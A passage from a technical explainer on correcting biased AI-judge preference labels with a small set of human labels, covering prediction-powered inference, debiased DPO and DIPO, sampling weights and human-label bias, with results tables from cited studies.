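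*PPI++* (2023) introduced this tuning to machine learning and describes it as essentially never worse than using human labels alone. That holds for large samples, but the developer has to estimate the best weight from the human labels too. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, tuning with an estimated weight helps only if the correlation between the model and human labels is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.04 with 500 human labels, which almost any judge will exceed, but 0.24 with 20. Tuning is therefore risky for a developer who divides the human labels among many small groups. Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in half avoids this but raises the required correlation to 0.35 with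 20 labels.

With the best weight and unlimited model labels, *n* human labels are worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If both pick the longer answer about half the time, ρ is twice their rate of agreement minus one:

| Judge agrees with people on | 500 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 65% of pairs | 549 |
| 75% | 667 |
| 85% | 980 |
| 95% | 2,632 |

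Combining a small set of human labels with a large set of model labels brings modest gains unless the two agree very closely. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. Their result is about evaluating models, but it suggests caution when a developer uses an older judge to label a stronger policy's answers.

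### One correction for two policies

A correction based on the average error can mislead a developer who uses it to compare groups. Suppose two policies are equally good, but the judge overstates policy X's win rate against a baseline by 12 points and policy Y's by 2 points, perhaps because X writes longer answers. If the human-labelled sample contains equal numbers from each policy, the average error is 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from both win rates still leaves X ahead by 10 points.

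Mozer shows that more human labels don't reduce this error, because a correction shared by both groups cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. The developer can fix this by estimating the judge's error separately for each policy. The same problem can arise if one version of the judge labelled the 500 shared pairs and an upgraded version labelled the 10,000.

### Correcting the training loss

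The corrected figure of 58% doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so the developer can't simply fix them. But the quantity that training minimises, the loss, is also an average over pairs, so the same correction works on it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, proposed this in February 2026 and revised the paper in December. They call the method debiased DPO, or DB-DPO. Its loss is

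$$L_{\text{model labels}} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell_j(\text{model label}) - \ell_j(\text{human label})\right]$$

where $L_{\text{model labels}}$ is the average DPO loss on the large set, $\ell_j$ is the DPO loss on one shared pair, and $w_j$ is a weight. When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals the lead that the policy's scores give to the answer the person chose. Subtracting the bracket therefore rewards the policy for increasing that lead.

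At the start of DPO, every label has equal weight, so the push towards long answers is proportional to how far the longer answer's share of wins exceeds 50%. In the example, this excess is 18 points with the model labels and 8 with the correction. DB-DPO makes this correction without the developer having to name length as a suspect attribute, which BA-DPO requires.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to image generators and shows that it amounts to exaggerating the human labels. Suppose people label one pair in five, and that 1 means A is better and 0 means B is better. If the judge's label is 0 and the person's is 1, the pair's training target becomes 0 + 5 × (1 − 0) = 5. The difference is multiplied by 5 because each disagreement has to represent those in the pairs that people did not check.

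A target of 5 can cause problems because no predicted probability can reach it. With an ordinary label, the benefit of widening the gap between the two scores fades as the gap grows, but with a target of 5 it doesn't, so a policy that memorises those few pairs can keep lowering its loss indefinitely. Xia and colleagues made only one pass over the preference data in their revised tests, which limits memorisation.

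### Human labels from another source

The weights in DB-DPO matter when the human labels come from elsewhere, such as a public dataset of answers by other models. The judge's average error on those answers may differ from its error on the developer's own. Xia and colleagues weight each pair by how much more likely the developer's model is to write its two answers:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{own}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{other}}(y_1 \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{own}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{other}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

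If the developer's model is twice as likely as the other source to write each answer in a pair, the pair gets a weight of four. When the other source's probabilities are unknown, a developer can train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and convert its output into weights. Weighting cannot make up for kinds of answers that are missing from the human-labelled data.

Xia and colleagues kept their weights between 0.8 and 1.25 so that a few pairs could not dominate. This also limits how large a mismatch the weights can correct. In their test on summaries, the weights raised the policy's win rate from 74.0% to 74.6%, a gain within the margin of error.

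The same paper proposes debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. DIPO directly optimises the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the starting model's. The policy writes new answers throughout training, the judge compares them with the starting model's answers, and the method subtracts the judge's estimated error. In theory, DIPO works if either the judge or the weights are accurate. It needs more computation, because the developer has to keep generating and judging answers.

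### Tests with planted biases

In the February version of the paper, Xia and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels at random, which tests resistance to noise more than to bias. For the December revision, they built three judges that follow a biased rule in some pairs and use a small model's own verdict in the rest. The table shows how often each policy's answers won:

| Task | Planted rule | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on clean labels only |
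|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Pick the first review unless the other is clearly more positive | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries of forum posts | Pick the longer summary if the difference exceeds 4.5 words | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Replies to one message | Pick the reply that the judge model itself finds clearly more probable | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The mixed labels are the biased ones plus a smaller number of clean ones, with both treated as equally reliable. DB-DPO closed 55% of the gap between mixed and clean labels for reviews, 29% for summaries and 35% for replies.

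The number of clean labels matters too. In their main test on summaries, Xia and colleagues had clean labels for 20% of the 14,764 prompts, and they also tried other shares. With clean labels for 10% of prompts, DB-DPO reached 73.4%, slightly more than the 72.5% for ordinary DPO with 30%. With 5%, DB-DPO still beat mixing, by 69.5% to 67.1%.

The clean labels in these tests came from models, not people. A sentiment model labeled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the summaries and replies. Haiku also judged the final summaries and replies, so part of the improvement may come from imitating Haiku. DB-DPO's advantage over mixed labels shrank to 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for replies when the judge was GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training. The advantage for replies is within the margin of error, and the margins don't account for chance differences between training runs.

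A planted rule is simpler than a real judge's habits, which may vary from topic to topic. The rule for film reviews also favours one answer position, which a developer could have detected without human labels by swapping the order of the answers.

DIPO's results were less consistent. When Haiku judged the summaries, the correction raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8%, but when GPT-6 Luna judged them, it lowered the rate from 67.7% to 67.0%. DIPO+, a variant that also trains directly on the clean labels, did better, with win rates of 75.8% under Haiku and 72.2% under GPT-6 Luna.

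### The missing comparison

Xia and colleagues did not train a policy on the small clean set alone, a serious omission because their judges disagreed with the clean labels on 33% to 37% of pairs. At the start of training, each clean label pushes the policy half a unit up or down, for a variance of about 0.25. The correction pushes it a whole unit when the labels disagree and not at all when they agree, so its variance is roughly the disagreement rate. Above about 25% disagreement, the correction is therefore noisier than the clean labels alone, and DB-DPO has no λ to reduce it. Adding direct training on the clean labels, as DIPO+ does, raised the win rate for reviews from 73.5% to 86.8%, which is another reason to doubt the correction without a clean-only comparison.

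Pham and colleagues did make this comparison for image generators. They had 1,250 pairs with human labels and 3,750 with labels from a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. PickScore, a model trained to predict people's preferences between images, scored the results. On one dataset, where Qwen agreed with people on 83% of pairs, the smaller of two generators got these scores:

| Training labels | PickScore |
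|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, mixed | 21.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, corrected | 21.91 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 |

Training on the human labels plus the uncorrected model labels did slightly worse than training on the human labels alone, but the policy trained with correction matched one trained on four times as many human labels. Correction also did better than using only the small human set in the other three combinations of generator and dataset. The gains were smaller on the dataset where Qwen agreed with people on 93% of pairs, presumably because there was less to correct.

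Human raters confirmed part of this. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected generator to the mixed one in 54.1% of comparisons, and preferred the generator trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one in 54.0%. They did not compare the corrected generator with the one trained on 1,250 human labels.

The correction can also produce a worse generator than the human labels alone. When Pham and colleagues flipped half of the model labels at random, the corrected generator scored 21.65, compared with 21.76 from human labels alone. With labels from CLIP, an older image model that also agreed with people only half the time, the corrected generator stayed close to its best score. Overall agreement with people is therefore not enough to predict whether the correction will help, so a developer should always train on the human labels alone for comparison.

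### Which pairs should people label?

A natural choice is to send people the pairs on which the judge seems unsure, such as those where its verdict changes with the order. That makes sense for fixing individual labels but can ruin the correction. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs are doubtful and 8,000 are clear:

| | Doubtful pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Judge's excess preference for the longer answer | 20 points | 5 points |
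| Disagreement with people | 40% | 8% |
| Human labels in proportion to size | 100 | 400 |
| Most precise division of 500 human labels | 175 | 325 |

The judge's average error is 8 points. If people label only doubtful pairs, the developer subtracts 20 points from the whole set, which is 12 too many. Survey statisticians avoid this by choosing the sample at random. *Model-Assisted Survey Estimation with Modern Prediction*, by Breidt and Opsomer, describes an approach in which this random choice is the only source of randomness, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the judge behaves.

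Random selection can give some pairs a higher chance of being labeled than others. Mozer recommends Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which makes the number of labels in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the judge's errors there. The developer then estimates the error in each group and weights the estimates by group size. In the example, 175 labels instead of 100 go to doubtful pairs, and the standard error of the correction falls from 1.6 points to 1.5. This gain is useful but small, given that the scheme requires a good guess at the judge's error rates in advance.

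For training, the developer can instead weight each shared pair by one over its chance of selection. A clear pair has a 4.1% chance here and a doubtful one 8.8%, so each clear pair counts about twice as much. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2025) shows that this standard survey method also works for prediction-powered inference. The developer has to record the chances of selection, and none can be zero.

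The human labels used for the correction should also be separate from any used to build the judge. If a developer picks the judge's instruction for its agreement with 500 human labels, the judge will look more accurate on those 500 than it is on other examples, and the correction will be too small. Pham and colleagues saw something similar when the model labels came from the generator being trained, which had already learned from the human labels. Correction then raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84.

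*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the number of human labels. In the first example, with 15% disagreement, a standard error of one point requires about 1,800 human labels with the judge and 2,400 without it. Even if the judge's labels are almost free, using them reduces the number of human labels needed by only about a quarter.

### When the human labels are biased too

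All these methods treat people's verdicts as the standard. If people also prefer longer answers by five points more than they should, the corrected 58% should be 53%, and collecting more labels from the same people will not reveal the error. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The people in their data favoured photorealistic images, even ones that missed part of the requested style, and the method corrects only the difference between the model's preferences and those people's.

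A biased standard can also make a good correction look bad. Xu and colleagues, who tried to remove judges' preference for wordiness, also tested their method on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt. After correcting for length, they recovered 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. GPT-4 itself favors detailed answers, so we can't tell from this result whether the longer answers were better or the ranking was biased.

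Random mistakes by people matter less, but they pull every percentage towards 50%, as randomly flipped model labels do. They also limit how useful a judge can appear. If two people agree on only 75% of pairs because each makes occasional random mistakes, a perfect judge would agree with either of them on about 85%, and its labels would only double the value of the human ones.

The developer should take the same precautions with people as with a judge, such as randomising the order of the answers, and should ask both the same question. If people can call a tie and the judge can't, part of the measured error comes from this difference in options and would remain even if the judge shared people's views exactly.

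A developer can do better by buying fewer labels of higher quality. Suppose the same money buys either 500 quick labels that share a five-point bias towards length, or 125 careful labels without that bias, from people who check the facts and have time to read both answers. With 15% disagreement in both cases, the typical error is 5.3 points for the quick labels, nearly all from bias, and 3.4 points for the careful ones, all from chance. The developer can estimate the chance error from the labels themselves, but finding the bias, as with a judge, requires outside evidence, such as pairs with the same content at two lengths.
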